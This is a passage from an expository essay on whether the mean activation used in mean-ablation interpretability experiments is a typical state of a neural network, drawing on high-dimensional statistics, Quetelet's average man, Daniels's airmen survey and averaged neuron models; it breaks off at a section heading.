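# Whether the mean activation is a typical state of a neural network

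## What counts as the normal state of a network

Researchers use mean ablation to find out what a part of a neural network does. They run the network as usual but replace that part's output with its average over many other inputs, then measure how much the network's answer changes. The usual justification is that the average represents the part's normal state, so the replacement removes what the part contributed on this input and disturbs little else. This statistical claim can fail because an average may be a value that never occurs, just as the rolls of a fair die average 3.5, which is not a possible roll.

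### Activations, components and ablation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. The activation of a part of the network is the number, or vector (list of numbers), that the part produces on a given input. A component is any part whose activation a researcher can replace, from a single neuron, which produces one number, to a whole layer.

Most experiments on mean ablation use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a communication channel that all the components share. The stream starts with a vector encoding the token. Each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and each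 MLP (a block of neurons that works on one token at a time) then reads the stream, computes a vector and adds it back in. Because these contributions add up, a component in an early layer can influence every later layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for many of these experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that does not depend on the current input. If the network then does worse at a task, researchers infer that the component was contributing to that task, much as in lesion studies in neurology.

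### Why an ablation needs a baseline

Researchers cannot remove an activation from the residual stream and leave nothing in its place, because later components compute on whatever vector is there, and a vector always has some value. So they have to choose a replacement value, called the baseline, and the measured effect is always the effect of switching from the real activation to that baseline.

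Setting a component's output to zero makes it add nothing to the stream, but the output may never be near zero in normal operation. Suppose a neuron's output averages 5 and stays between 4.8 and 5.2 on every input. Setting it to zero moves it 25 times further from its average than any input does, and the later layers, which were trained on values of about 5, receive a value far outside that range. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the recipient's name in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. They called zero an arbitrary value, suggested that later components might depend on the average activation as a built-in constant, and reported that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used the mean over a reference distribution, which is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, on which the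 researcher collects activations.

A line of algebra shows the difference between the two baselines. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into its reference mean and a deviation that depends on the input:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both the mean activation μ and the deviation from it on input x, δ(x). Mean ablation removes only δ(x), so it keeps whatever is the same across the reference distribution.

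The choice of baseline can change results considerably. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over a task when a researcher disables the heads that normally do it. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros as the baseline and 0.753 with means, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Activations from other inputs scored 0.691, and random noise matched to the real activations scored 0.699. But the choice hardly mattered when Li and Subramani repeated their ablations of whole heads and MLPs with means instead of zeros, as the two sets of accuracy drops correlated at 0.97.

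The mean has since become a common baseline, and researchers mostly justify it by saying that it keeps the network close to normal. *Beyond Importance* (2026) describes mean ablation as the standard way to delete a component without "distributional shock". In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) say that mean ablation and resample ablation, which uses the activation from another, randomly drawn input, are among the methods that keep a model closer to its usual range of activations. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They ablated the units that respond most strongly to grammar in seven language models, and they describe the mean baseline as giving a unit "the value it typically takes for grammatical sentences".

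The mean will often be closer than zero to a unit's usual range. The claim that a unit typically takes its mean value is much stronger, and averaging doesn't guarantee it. In the same experiment, mean and zero ablation gave almost identical results in five of the seven models (correlations of 0.988 to 0.999), because the mean activations were tiny, around one ten-thousandth or less. A mean that close to zero is consistent with units that always stay near zero, but equally with units that swing between +3 and −3 and are hardly ever near zero.

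### Two senses of "normal"

"Normal" can also describe how things ought to be, regardless of how often they are that way. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, distinguish this prescriptive sense from a descriptive one, about what mostly happens. The prescriptive sense covers morals, laws and company policies, and also proper functioning, since there is a way a heart or a car engine ought to work whatever most of them do. A component that garbles every Finnish sentence is normal in the descriptive sense but faulty in the prescriptive one. Ordinary speakers blend the two. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked three separate groups for the average, ideal and normal number of hours of television a person watches in a day. The answers averaged 4.00, 2.34 and 3.03 respectively, and "normal" fell between average and ideal in 14 of their 20 topics. Halpern and Hitchcock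 also combine both senses, in a single ranking of situations from more to less normal. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) objects to this, and represents statistical normality by probabilities and norms separately. The two senses are easy to separate for activations, because researchers can count how often a state occurs, and an average of activations doesn't show how the component ought to behave. Mean ablation concerns normality in the statistical sense.

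Even the statistical sense of normality needs more care than it usually gets. Halpern and Hitchcock define the descriptive sense as being "the statistical mode or mean (or close to it)". The mode, or most frequent value, is the same as the mean for a bell curve, but the two may lie far apart in a distribution with several peaks. This ambiguity is not a problem for their theory, which needs only some ranking of situations and leaves open what supplies it. It is a problem for an ablation, because the researcher has to put one particular vector into the network.

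### Four properties a normal state might have

Suppose a component's activation is a vector of three numbers that marks whether a text is in English, French or German. It takes only the values (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), equally often, so its mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). No text produces this mean, and training has not determined how later layers respond to it. The component has no state for "language unknown", although the mean could easily be read as one.

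Is the mean the normal state of this component? "Statistically normal" bundles together at least four properties, and the mean has one of them.

The mean is *central*, meaning near the middle of the activations. Each of the three real states lies √(2/3), or about 0.82, from the mean, so their average squared distance from it is 2/3. Their average squared distance from (1,0,0) is 4/3, twice as much. No point has a smaller average squared distance to the activations than the mean, which is the main argument for using it.

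A *dense* state sits at a peak of the distribution, where it is more probable than the states around it. This component's distribution has three peaks, one at each of its states, and the mean is not dense because it has probability zero.

The mean activation is also not *typical*, in the sense of lying in the region that contains almost all draws from the distribution. This sense is narrower than Halpern and Hitchcock's. For them, "birds typically fly" means both that most birds fly and that flying is characteristic of birds, while the sense used here corresponds only to the first part.

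Finally, it is not *realised*: no input from the reference distribution actually produces it. Researchers call such an activation off-distribution.

In the three-state component, the properties dense, typical and realised coincide, but they need not in a larger one. Suppose a component consists of 100 neurons, each of which is on (1) for 90% of inputs and off (0) for the rest, independently of the others. The most probable state has every neuron on, with probability 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. On more than nine inputs in ten, between 5 and 15 neurons are off. Any particular pattern with ten neurons off is 3.5 billion times less probable than the all-on state, but there are about 17 trillion such patterns, so together they are far more probable. The all-on state is therefore dense and occasionally realised, but far from typical. It is also closer to the mean than the states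 the component usually takes, at distance 1 compared with 3 for a pattern with ten neurons off. Similarly, nearly all the points in a bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions lie in a thin shell at some distance from the centre.

A state can be realised and have none of the other properties. If one garbled web page in a million drives the language component to (5,0,0), that state has been realised, but nobody would call it normal. A state can also be typical without being realised. Real activations don't fall on three exact points, and if English texts produce a scatter around (1,0,0), a point midway between two neighbouring measurements is typical of English texts even if no text ever produces exactly that activation.

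| State | Central | Dense | Typical | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three-state component, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | yes | no | no | no |
| One of its real states, (1,0,0) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| All 100 neurons on | yes | yes | no | rarely |
| A one-in-a-million stray, (5,0,0) | no | no | no | once in a million inputs |

A researcher who wants a "normal" baseline therefore has to decide which property the experiment needs. If the concern is that later layers will receive an input they have never processed, centrality is irrelevant and the last two columns matter most. If the aim is to disturb the stream as little as possible on average, centrality is the right criterion.

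### Normal relative to which inputs

Whether a state has any of these properties depends on the reference distribution. If 98% of the texts are English and the rest are split evenly between French and German, the mean of the language component is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which is very close to a real state. If the same network is given only English texts, the mean is (1, 0, 0), which has all four properties. Psychologists who study how people judge causes have faced the same ambiguity. *Two Types of Typicality* (2012) argues that a statistical norm can be the norm of one individual or of a whole population, and that researchers had been treating the two as one.

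Published mean ablations average over very different sets of activations. Wang and colleagues chose to average over sentences with three unrelated names instead of sentences from the task they were studying. In the task's sentences, one of the names always appears twice, and averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which is a large part of what the network needs to solve the task. They took a separate mean for each sentence template because the grammatical role of a given position changes between templates. Kryvosheieva and colleagues averaged over the last tokens of grammatical sentences. *Conditional Co-Ablation* pools all token positions from 96 prompts. Li and Subramani took a separate mean at each position, over altered versions of the task's prompts that have a different right answer. Applied to the same attention head, these procedures would generally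 give four different vectors, any of which could reasonably be called the head's mean activation.

Even the number of prompts used to compute the mean matters. Miller and colleagues re-tested the set of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They switched off the network's other heads with mean ablation and measured how much of the full model's preference for the right name remained. The more three-name prompts they averaged over, the larger the remaining share was.

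## What the mean guarantees

For any chosen set of inputs, the mean activation has two exact properties that make it a reasonable baseline. It minimises the average squared distance to the activations, and replacing each activation with it leaves the average output unchanged wherever the later computation is linear. Both properties hold even if the network never produces the mean.

### The closest fixed point

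Suppose a researcher replaces a component's activation a with some fixed vector c. On average, this moves the activation by a squared distance of

E‖a − c‖² = E‖a − μ‖² + ‖μ − c‖²

E is the average over the reference distribution, μ is the mean activation and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The equation follows from writing a − c as (a − μ) + (μ − c), expanding the square and averaging. The cross term, 2(μ − c)·E(a − μ), is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. The first term on the right, tr Σ, is the total variance of the activation. The covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair off the diagonal, and the trace tr adds up the diagonal. This term does not depend on c, and the second term is zero only if c = μ, so the mean gives the smallest possible total.

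Mean ablation moves the activation by an expected squared distance of tr Σ. Zero ablation adds ‖μ‖² to this, which is large for any component whose average is far from zero. Resample ablation doubles the mean-ablation distance to 2 tr Σ, because the replacement varies as much as the original does.

Squared distance weights every direction equally, so a difference of length 1 counts the same whether the later layers respond strongly to changes in that direction or not at all.

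### When the later computation is linear

Suppose the later layers compute f(a) = Wa + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Then E f(a) = Wμ + b = f(μ), so the output at the mean equals the mean output. On input x, mean ablation removes the deviation δ(x), which subtracts Wδ(x) from the output. These changes average to zero over the reference distribution.

Part of a transformer is close to linear. The residual stream is a running sum, and the last step, which turns it into a score for each possible next token, is linear apart from a rescaling of the vector. On this direct path from a head to the scores, mean ablation does roughly what its users want. But the head's output also passes through later heads and MLPs, which are not linear, and the accuracy or loss that researchers usually compute from the scores is not linear either.

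### When the later computation is curved

For a curved function, the output at the mean generally differs from the mean output. Near the mean, a smooth function is approximately

f(μ + δ) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where ∇f(μ) holds the slopes at the mean and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature. Now average over inputs. The slope term disappears because δ averages to zero, and the average of δᵀHδ is tr(HΣ), which leaves

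E f(a) − f(μ) ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

The gap is large if the function curves strongly in the directions in which the activations vary. Halving the spread of the activations cuts the gap to a quarter. The gap can be small even when the ablation changes the output a lot on individual inputs, because upward curvature in one direction can cancel downward curvature in another.

The second derivative of f(a) = a² is 2 everywhere, so the formula is exact, and the gap between the mean output and the output at the mean activation equals the variance. If a neuron's activation is +3 on half of inputs and −3 on the other half, the output is 9 on every input. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, which changes the output to 0.

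Something similar happens when a later component multiplies two activations, as attention heads do. If two neurons each take the values +1 and −1, always with the same sign, their product is always 1. Replacing one of them with its mean of 0 makes the product always 0. The formula above leaves out this effect because it holds the rest of the network fixed, while here the other neuron varies with the ablated one.

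The formula can also fail for the rectified linear unit, the most common threshold unit, which computes f(a) = max(0, a). Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the formula gives no gap unless the mean falls exactly there. This is correct if all the activations lie on one side of the threshold. But if the input is −5 half the time and 1 the other half, the output at the mean of −2 is 0, while the average output is 0.5. For a normally distributed input with standard deviation σ, the gap is about 0.40σ when the mean is at the threshold, 0.08σ when it is one standard deviation away, and 0.008σ when it is two away.

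The mean is a good stand-in for the activations when they vary little compared with the distance over which the later computation becomes noticeably nonlinear. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the mean, like zero, a "heuristic point estimate". Curvature in the later computation is one reason it can be a poor estimate.

### Why none of this makes the mean a real state

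All these results depend only on the mean and the covariance. The neuron that swings between +3 and −3 has mean 0 and variance 9, and so does a neuron whose activations follow a bell curve with that mean and variance. The least-squares result, the linear result and the second-order formula are therefore the same for both, even though 0 is the most probable value of the second neuron and the first never produces it.

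The mean activation always lies in the convex hull of the activations, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If the activations fill that region, the mean lies where activations occur, but if they form a ring, a bent strip or several separate clumps, it may lie in a gap between them.

### Quetelet's average man

The same dispute arose over human beings in the nineteenth century. In *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, published in French in 1835, the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet averaged people's heights, weights, strength and tendency to crime into an "average man". In a preface to the 1842 English translation, he wrote that recognising an anomaly first requires "the type constituting the normal or healthy condition", and he proposed to establish average proportions for each age and the limits of variation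 around them. This joins the two senses of normality, since a healthy condition is one that a body ought to have. Quetelet also compared the average man to a body's centre of gravity (*Adolphe Quetelet Quotes*, Today in Science History), but an object's centre of gravity can lie outside its material, as a ring's does.

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot objected in 1843 that averages of different measurements may not fit together. If you average the sides of many right triangles, the three averages will not generally make a right triangle. For example, averaging triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 12, 5, 13 gives a triangle with sides 7.5, 4.5 and 9, whose largest angle is about 94 degrees. Unless the triangles all have the same shape, averaging always makes the longest side too long for a right triangle. The area doesn't match either. The original triangles have areas of 6 and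 30, which average 18, but the averaged triangle has an area of about 16.8. Cournot thought that the averaged organs of an animal species would probably be incompatible in the same way, and even incompatible with life. According to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), he held that the average man was physiologically impossible.

Quetelet answered by sorting thirty men aged twenty into three groups of ten with the same average height. He found that the other parts of the body had almost the same averages in each group, and said that measuring one man three times would have produced larger differences. But this shows only that the averages are stable from group to group. Three large random batches of right triangles would also give three nearly identical average triangles, and none of those averages would be a right triangle.

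Quetelet also discussed an objection from a German pastor named Lehmann. One boy may stop growing at fourteen and shoot up at fifteen, while another stops at fifteen and shoots up at sixteen. Averaging heights at each age smooths out the pause and the spurt, even if every boy goes through both. Quetelet replied that the spurts were largely a product of civilised habits and did not disturb the course of nature. He was treating the average curve as how boys ought to grow, which measurements of actual boys could not refute.

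Cournot's argument shows that an average can be impossible, but gives no evidence that the average human body is. He also observed that the mean of a linear function's values is the function of its inputs' means, and that any function is nearly linear if its inputs vary little. The average man is also useful for some purposes. A nation's bread consumption is the population times the average person's consumption, whether or not anybody eats that amount, because a total is linear. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* likewise counts the average man as useful "as an average producer and consumer", and reports that Maurice Fréchet replaced him in 1949 with a closely related "typical" man.

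### Ten measurements of 4,063 airmen

A century after Cournot, Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for the average man in a US Air Force survey of flying personnel. *Anthropometry Of Flying Personnel* (Hertzberg, Churchill and Daniels, 1954) later published 132 body measurements from the survey. Daniels picked ten of these that mattered for clothing design, and expected cockpit measurements to give much the same result. He counted a man as "approximately average" on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which usually included between a quarter and a third of the men. He removed everyone who failed the first measurement, then everyone who failed the second, and so on.

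| Measurement | Men in the average band | Men left after this step | Expected if measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
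| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

None of the 4,063 men was approximately average on all ten measurements. The last column multiplies the shares of men in each band, which assumes the measurements are independent. On that assumption, only about one man in 350,000 would be average on all ten. Body measurements are correlated, so the real men stayed in the average range for more steps than this predicts. Daniels checked 100 measurements of one man who was average on the first nine and found only 62 within the middle 40% of the population.

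Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated Daniels's procedure with a slightly wider band of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of 6,068 US military personnel passed all ten steps, and none of 2,391 civilians from North America and Europe did. Daniels found no one who passed every step, but these results show that such people exist, though they are extremely rare.

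This is partly because the band is narrow. If it had extended a full standard deviation either side of the mean, and the measurements were bell-shaped and independent, about 90 of Daniels's men would have fallen within it on all ten measurements. With twenty measurements, only about two would have. Any fixed band excludes nearly everyone if there are enough independent measurements.

Unlike Cournot, Daniels gives no reason to think that the average body is impossible, and his figures suggest that it is viable. The men's heights averaged 175.5 cm with a standard deviation of 6.2 cm. If all the men had the same build, so that weight grew with the cube of height, the second-order formula would put the weight of a man of average height only about 0.4% below the average weight. Every particular combination of ten measurements is rare, but in a bell-shaped cloud no other region of the same size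 and shape contains more men than the one centred on the mean. Most men are still some distance from the mean, in the thin shell described earlier, so the average man is not typical.

Daniels also made a practical point about design. The average airman was about 5 feet 9 inches tall. A doorway of that height would make about half the men stoop, while one of 6 feet 1 inch would suit 95% of them. The mean minimises squared error, which counts errors in either direction equally, but a doorway that is too low is much worse than one that is too high.

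### An averaged neuron that behaves like none of its sources

A model neuron built from the average of a group can behave unlike every neuron in the group. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) simulated 2,000 neurons that differed only in five conductances, which set how easily particular ions cross the cell's membrane and were each drawn at random from a fixed range. In 164 of these neurons, each burst of activity contained exactly one spike. Biologists often build model neurons from averaged measurements, so the team simulated a neuron with the average conductances of these 164. It fired three spikes per burst.

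The cause was the shape of the region that the one-spike neurons occupied. A neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start a second spike, and enough of a certain potassium conductance to recover from the first. One-spike neurons lack one or both, so they form an L on a plot of the two conductances. Typical examples had sodium and potassium values of 400 and 20, or 50 and 100. The mean was 283 and 38, which lies between the arms of the L, where both conductances are high enough for more spikes. Of 500 further neurons drawn from within one standard deviation of the mean, allowing for the covariances, only 28% fired one spike per burst.

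This failure is more serious than Daniels's because the averaged neuron lies outside the group, rather than being a rare member of it. It also resembles the squared neuron example above. All 164 neurons fire one spike, so the differences between them don't affect the spike count, yet replacing their conductances with the mean changes the count from one to three. Someone who read this as an ordinary ablation would conclude that those differences affected the count, when the replacement caused the entire change.

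Checking the conductances one at a time would not have revealed the problem either. Each histogram showed a tendency towards low values but no sign of two separate classes. The L shape appears only when the two conductances are plotted against each other, with one point per neuron.

This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the ranges of the conductances. They also measured three potassium conductances in 22 preparations of a real crab neuron and found three- to fourfold variation, but this does not establish that real neurons form an L. Averaging worked for every other group of bursting neurons in the simulation. For example, the average of the two-spike neurons fired two spikes. Marder (2023), looking back on the study she co-wrote, agrees in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* that means often do reflect the individuals behind them. The problem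 with averaging applies to mean ablation only if a network's activations also occupy a bent or divided region. Golowasch and colleagues recommend looking for such a region by plotting the relevant quantities against each other. This requires measuring the quantities together, which is technically difficult in an animal, but a researcher can record all of an artificial network's activations at once.

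## Why the mean is atypical in many dimensions

The region around the mean was empty for the one-spike neurons because their activations formed an L shape. It can also be empty for a cloud of activations with no bend, hole or gap, if the cloud varies in enough directions. In a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, probability density is highest at the mean, but with thousands of dimensions practically no sample falls close to it.

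### The typical set

Information theorists use "typical" in a technical sense. The surprisal of an outcome x is −log p(x), where p(x) is its probability, so rare outcomes have high surprisal. The entropy H of a distribution is its average surprisal. Suppose you draw N outcomes independently. The sequence belongs to the typical set if its surprisal per draw differs from the entropy by at most a small margin ε:

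|−(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H| ≤ ε

The surprisal per draw is an average of N independent quantities, so it converges to H as N grows. Therefore, for long sequences, the typical set has nearly all the probability, although it may contain only a tiny share of the possible sequences.

This definition applies to the component with 100 independent neurons, each on for 90% of inputs, if we treat the neurons' states on one input as a sequence of 100 draws. The entropy is 0.325 nats per neuron. A pattern with m neurons off has a surprisal of 0.105 + 0.022m nats per neuron, which matches the entropy at m = 10. With a margin of 0.11 nats, the typical set consists of the patterns with 5 to 15 neurons off. The all-on pattern has a surprisal of 0.105 nats per neuron, which is 0.22 below the entropy, so it is outside the set. It is too probable to be typical, because the definition excludes outcomes with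 unusually high as well as unusually low probability.

### The thin shell

A standard Gaussian vector x has d independent coordinates, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. Each square averages 1 and has variance 2, so

E‖x‖² = d and Var ‖x‖² = 2d

The standard deviation of the squared length, √(2d), grows more slowly than its average, d. In Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, the residual stream has d = 4,096 dimensions, so the squared length is 4,096 ± 90.5. Near a length of 64, a change of 1 in squared length changes the length by about 1/128, so the length is 64 ± 0.7. This spread is about 0.7 in any large dimension. Nearly all draws therefore lie in a shell of radius 64 that is a few units thick, while the mean, with length 0, is at the centre. The course notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem* give a general bound.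 For any β up to √d, at most a share 3e^(−cβ²) of the probability lies more than β away from the radius √d, where c is a fixed constant.

The mean is nevertheless the densest point. The log-density of the standard Gaussian is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖²

which is highest at x = 0. The average draw has a log-density d/2 = 2,048 nats lower. The standard deviation of the log-density is √(d/2), or about 45 nats, so the mean is about 45 standard deviations above the average.

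Draws almost never land near the mean, where the density is highest, because that region has so little volume. The density at distance 64 from the mean is lower than at distance 32 by a factor of e^1536. But the volume of a thin layer of fixed thickness grows with the 4,095th power of its distance from the mean, so the layer at 64 is larger than the one at 32 by a factor of 2^4095, or about e^2838, and contains far more of the probability. The chance that a draw lands within 32 of the mean is less than one in 10^565, and a ball of that radius centered anywhere else is even less likely to contain a draw.

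Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, connected the shell to the typical set. For a single vector from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in each direction, the definition reduces to

½ |d − ‖x − μ‖²/σ²| ≤ ε

When d is 4,096, the left side is d/2, or 2,048, at the mean and below 90 for most draws. Dividing by d treats the vector as a sequence of d coordinates, as in the example of the 100 neurons. The gap per coordinate is ½ at the mean, whatever the dimension, and typically about 0.01 for a draw at this d. Their illustration is a Gaussian over images whose mean is a uniformly grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but samples from the Gaussian never look like it.

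### Effective dimension

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose a Gaussian cloud has covariance Σ. Along suitably rotated axes its coordinates are independent, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the squared distance from the mean is a sum of terms λᵢzᵢ², where each zᵢ follows a standard bell curve. Its average is the sum of the λᵢ, which is tr Σ, and its variance is twice the sum of the λᵢ², which is 2 tr(Σ²). The mean's squared distance from itself is 0, so it lies below the average by

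tr Σ / √(2 tr(Σ²)) = √(PR/2)

standard deviations, where PR = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) is the effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is k. Unequal variances make it smaller.

| Effective dimension (equal variances) | Standard deviations between the mean and the average squared distance | Share of draws within half the root-mean-square distance of the mean |
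|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 20 | 3.2 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 4,096 | 45 | less than 1 in 10^565 |

Whether the mean is typical depends on how many directions the activations actually vary in, not on the length of the vector. Many activations lie close to the mean when they vary in only two directions, but with 20 directions the mean is already unusual. Activation vectors of 4,096 numbers can fall into either case.

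The formula can understate how empty the region around the mean is. Suppose one direction has variance 1,000 and the other 4,095 have variance 1. The effective dimension drops to 26, and a squared distance of zero is only 3.6 standard deviations below the average. But the 4,095 ordinary directions contribute about 4,095 ± 90 to the squared distance on every draw, so no draw comes much closer to the mean than 60. The figure of 3.6 is small because the high-variance direction makes some draws very distant, which increases the standard deviation without bringing any draw closer to the mean.

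### Clouds that are not Gaussian

The shell also appears in log-concave distributions that are not bell curves. A distribution is log-concave if its log-density never curves upwards. Such distributions have a single peak or plateau and tails that fall off at least exponentially, and they include the uniform distribution on any convex shape, such as a cube. Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, proved that if a log-concave distribution has the same variance in every direction, the standard deviation of the length stays below a fixed constant however many dimensions there are. Mathematicians had conjectured this about two decades earlier.

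*Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality* (Chen and Klartag, 2026) gives the best possible constant. GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof, and Chen and Klartag checked and rewrote it. With variance 1 in each direction, the variance of the squared length is at most 8d, compared with 2d for the Gaussian. Independent exponential coordinates reach this bound. Even in this worst case, the mean of a 4,096-dimensional cloud is about 23 standard deviations below the average squared length. *Optimal MM\*, bounds for convex bodies* (Bizeul, 2026) describes a minor adaptation of the argument to unequal variances. Applied to the squared length, it gives a variance of at most 8 tr(Σ²), so the mean is at least √(PR/8) standard deviations below the average, half the Gaussian figure.

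Outside this family the conclusion can fail. Suppose a component outputs the zero vector on nine inputs in ten and a standard Gaussian vector of 4,096 numbers on the tenth. Its mean is zero and its variance is 0.1 in every direction, so its effective dimension is 4,096, and the Gaussian formula would put the mean 45 standard deviations below the average squared distance. But the mean is the component's most common output, and it is only a third of a standard deviation below that average. A component that usually outputs zero can therefore have a typical mean in any number of dimensions. A Gaussian component could have the same covariance, but a histogram of distances from the mean would distinguish the two, because this component's histogram has a spike at zero.

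A cloud of activations can also form a thick shell around its mean. For example, if an overall scale factor varies between inputs, half the vectors might lie at distance 32 from the mean and half at distance 96, with none near it. Whether the mean is typical depends on whether the distribution of distances reaches down to zero, which a researcher can check on recorded activations.

### Nearer to every activation than they are to each other

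It would be easy to conclude that the mean is far from every real activation. In the Gaussian example it is 64 units from a typical one, which sounds far. But real activations are even further from each other. As in the comparison of mean and resample ablation, two independent draws x and y are twice as far apart, in expected squared distance, as either is from the mean:

E‖x − μ‖² = tr Σ and E‖x − y‖² = 2 tr Σ

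Two independent draws are about 1.41 times as far from each other as each is from the mean, if the distances vary little. In 4,096 dimensions, with independent coordinates of variance 1, each draw is about 64 from the mean and the two draws are about 90.5 apart. The lines from the mean to the two draws are within a degree or two of perpendicular, so the three points nearly form a right triangle.

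Among a million draws, the one closest to the mean is about 61 away from it, whereas an ordinary draw is about 86 away from its nearest neighbour. If you added the mean to the collection, it would become the nearest neighbour of every draw.

The mean is atypical because no draw is as close to so many other draws. At least in a cloud without gaps, it is not atypical for being far from every observed point. If the draws form separate clumps, the squared distance between two draws is still, on average, twice the squared distance from a draw to the mean, but a draw can be much closer to its neighbours in the same clump than to the mean. In the three-state language component, two English texts are at distance 0 from each other, while each is 0.82 from the mean.

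### Four tests of the same point

Researchers who want to know whether a vector is normal have several tests to choose from. One is the vector's density under a model of the data. Another is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which measures each direction in units of its own standard deviation:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

They can also measure the vector's distance to the nearest recorded activation, or check whether its distance from the centre is typical of recorded activations. The tests give these results for a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions and a million recorded draws.

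| Test | Value at the mean | Value for ordinary draws | Counts as abnormal | Result for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-density below the peak | 0 | 2,048 ± 45 | large values | the most normal point possible |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 64 ± 0.7 | large values | the most normal point possible |
| Distance to nearest recorded draw | 61 | about 86 | large values | more normal than any draw |
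| Difference from the usual distance to the centre | 64 | usually below 1.4 | large values | more abnormal than any draw |

The tests disagree because they define abnormality differently, although they measure much the same thing here. In a standard Gaussian, density and Mahalanobis distance depend only on a vector's distance from the centre, and so does the distance to the nearest draw, apart from sampling noise. But people designed these three tests to catch outliers, such as a faulty sensor reading far outside the cloud, and normally use them one-sided, so they don't flag a point in the middle. Checking the distance from the centre in both directions also catches vectors that are too close. The other tests would flag the mean as well if they were two-sided, because no ordinary draw has such a high density, such a small Mahalanobis distance or such a close neighbour.

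When variances differ, how atypical the mean is also depends on the choice of distance. Mahalanobis distance gives each direction equal weight, so its effective dimension is the number of directions with nonzero variance. In the cloud with one direction of variance 1,000, the mean is 3.6 standard deviations below average in squared Euclidean distance and 45 below average in squared Mahalanobis distance.

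A researcher can correctly report that the mean has a high likelihood, or a small distance to the data, without showing that the mean is typical. The mean's squared length is 45 standard deviations from the average, but this does not put the mean outside the cloud.

### Typicality as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

The distinction between high density and typicality matters in practice for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. One method is to train a generative model, which estimates the density of its training data, and reject inputs with low density. This method failed with Glow, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow gives higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images, even though house numbers don't appear among the pictures it generates.

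Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the house numbers were in a dense but atypical region, like the centre of the Gaussian. Their test rejects an input if its surprisal is far above or far below the training-set average. Since one input gives little evidence, they mostly tested small batches. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly rejecting about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

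But results varied widely between models. When PixelCNN, a different generative model, was trained on pictures of clothing, the test rejected only about 1% of batches of 25 images of letters, no more than chance. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the gap was smaller for CIFAR-10 images than for new faces. Any test based on surprisal fails if unfamiliar inputs have about the same surprisal as familiar ones.

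Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject this explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argue that images of house numbers have zero probability in the true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, so even an unlimited sample would not include one, and that the generative model gives them a high density by mistake. They show that the mistake can be tiny. If there are a million familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones, moving just over 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar images makes each of them more probable than any familiar image.

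This dispute is about why image models fail. It doesn't affect the result for the Gaussian, whose density is known exactly and whose mean has high density but is atypical. It does matter for mean activations, because if a density model fitted to activations gives the mean a high density, the model may be wrong about a region that had no training data. For example, a Gaussian fitted to the three-state language component would peak at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where the true probability is zero.

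### Does one vector have a typical set?

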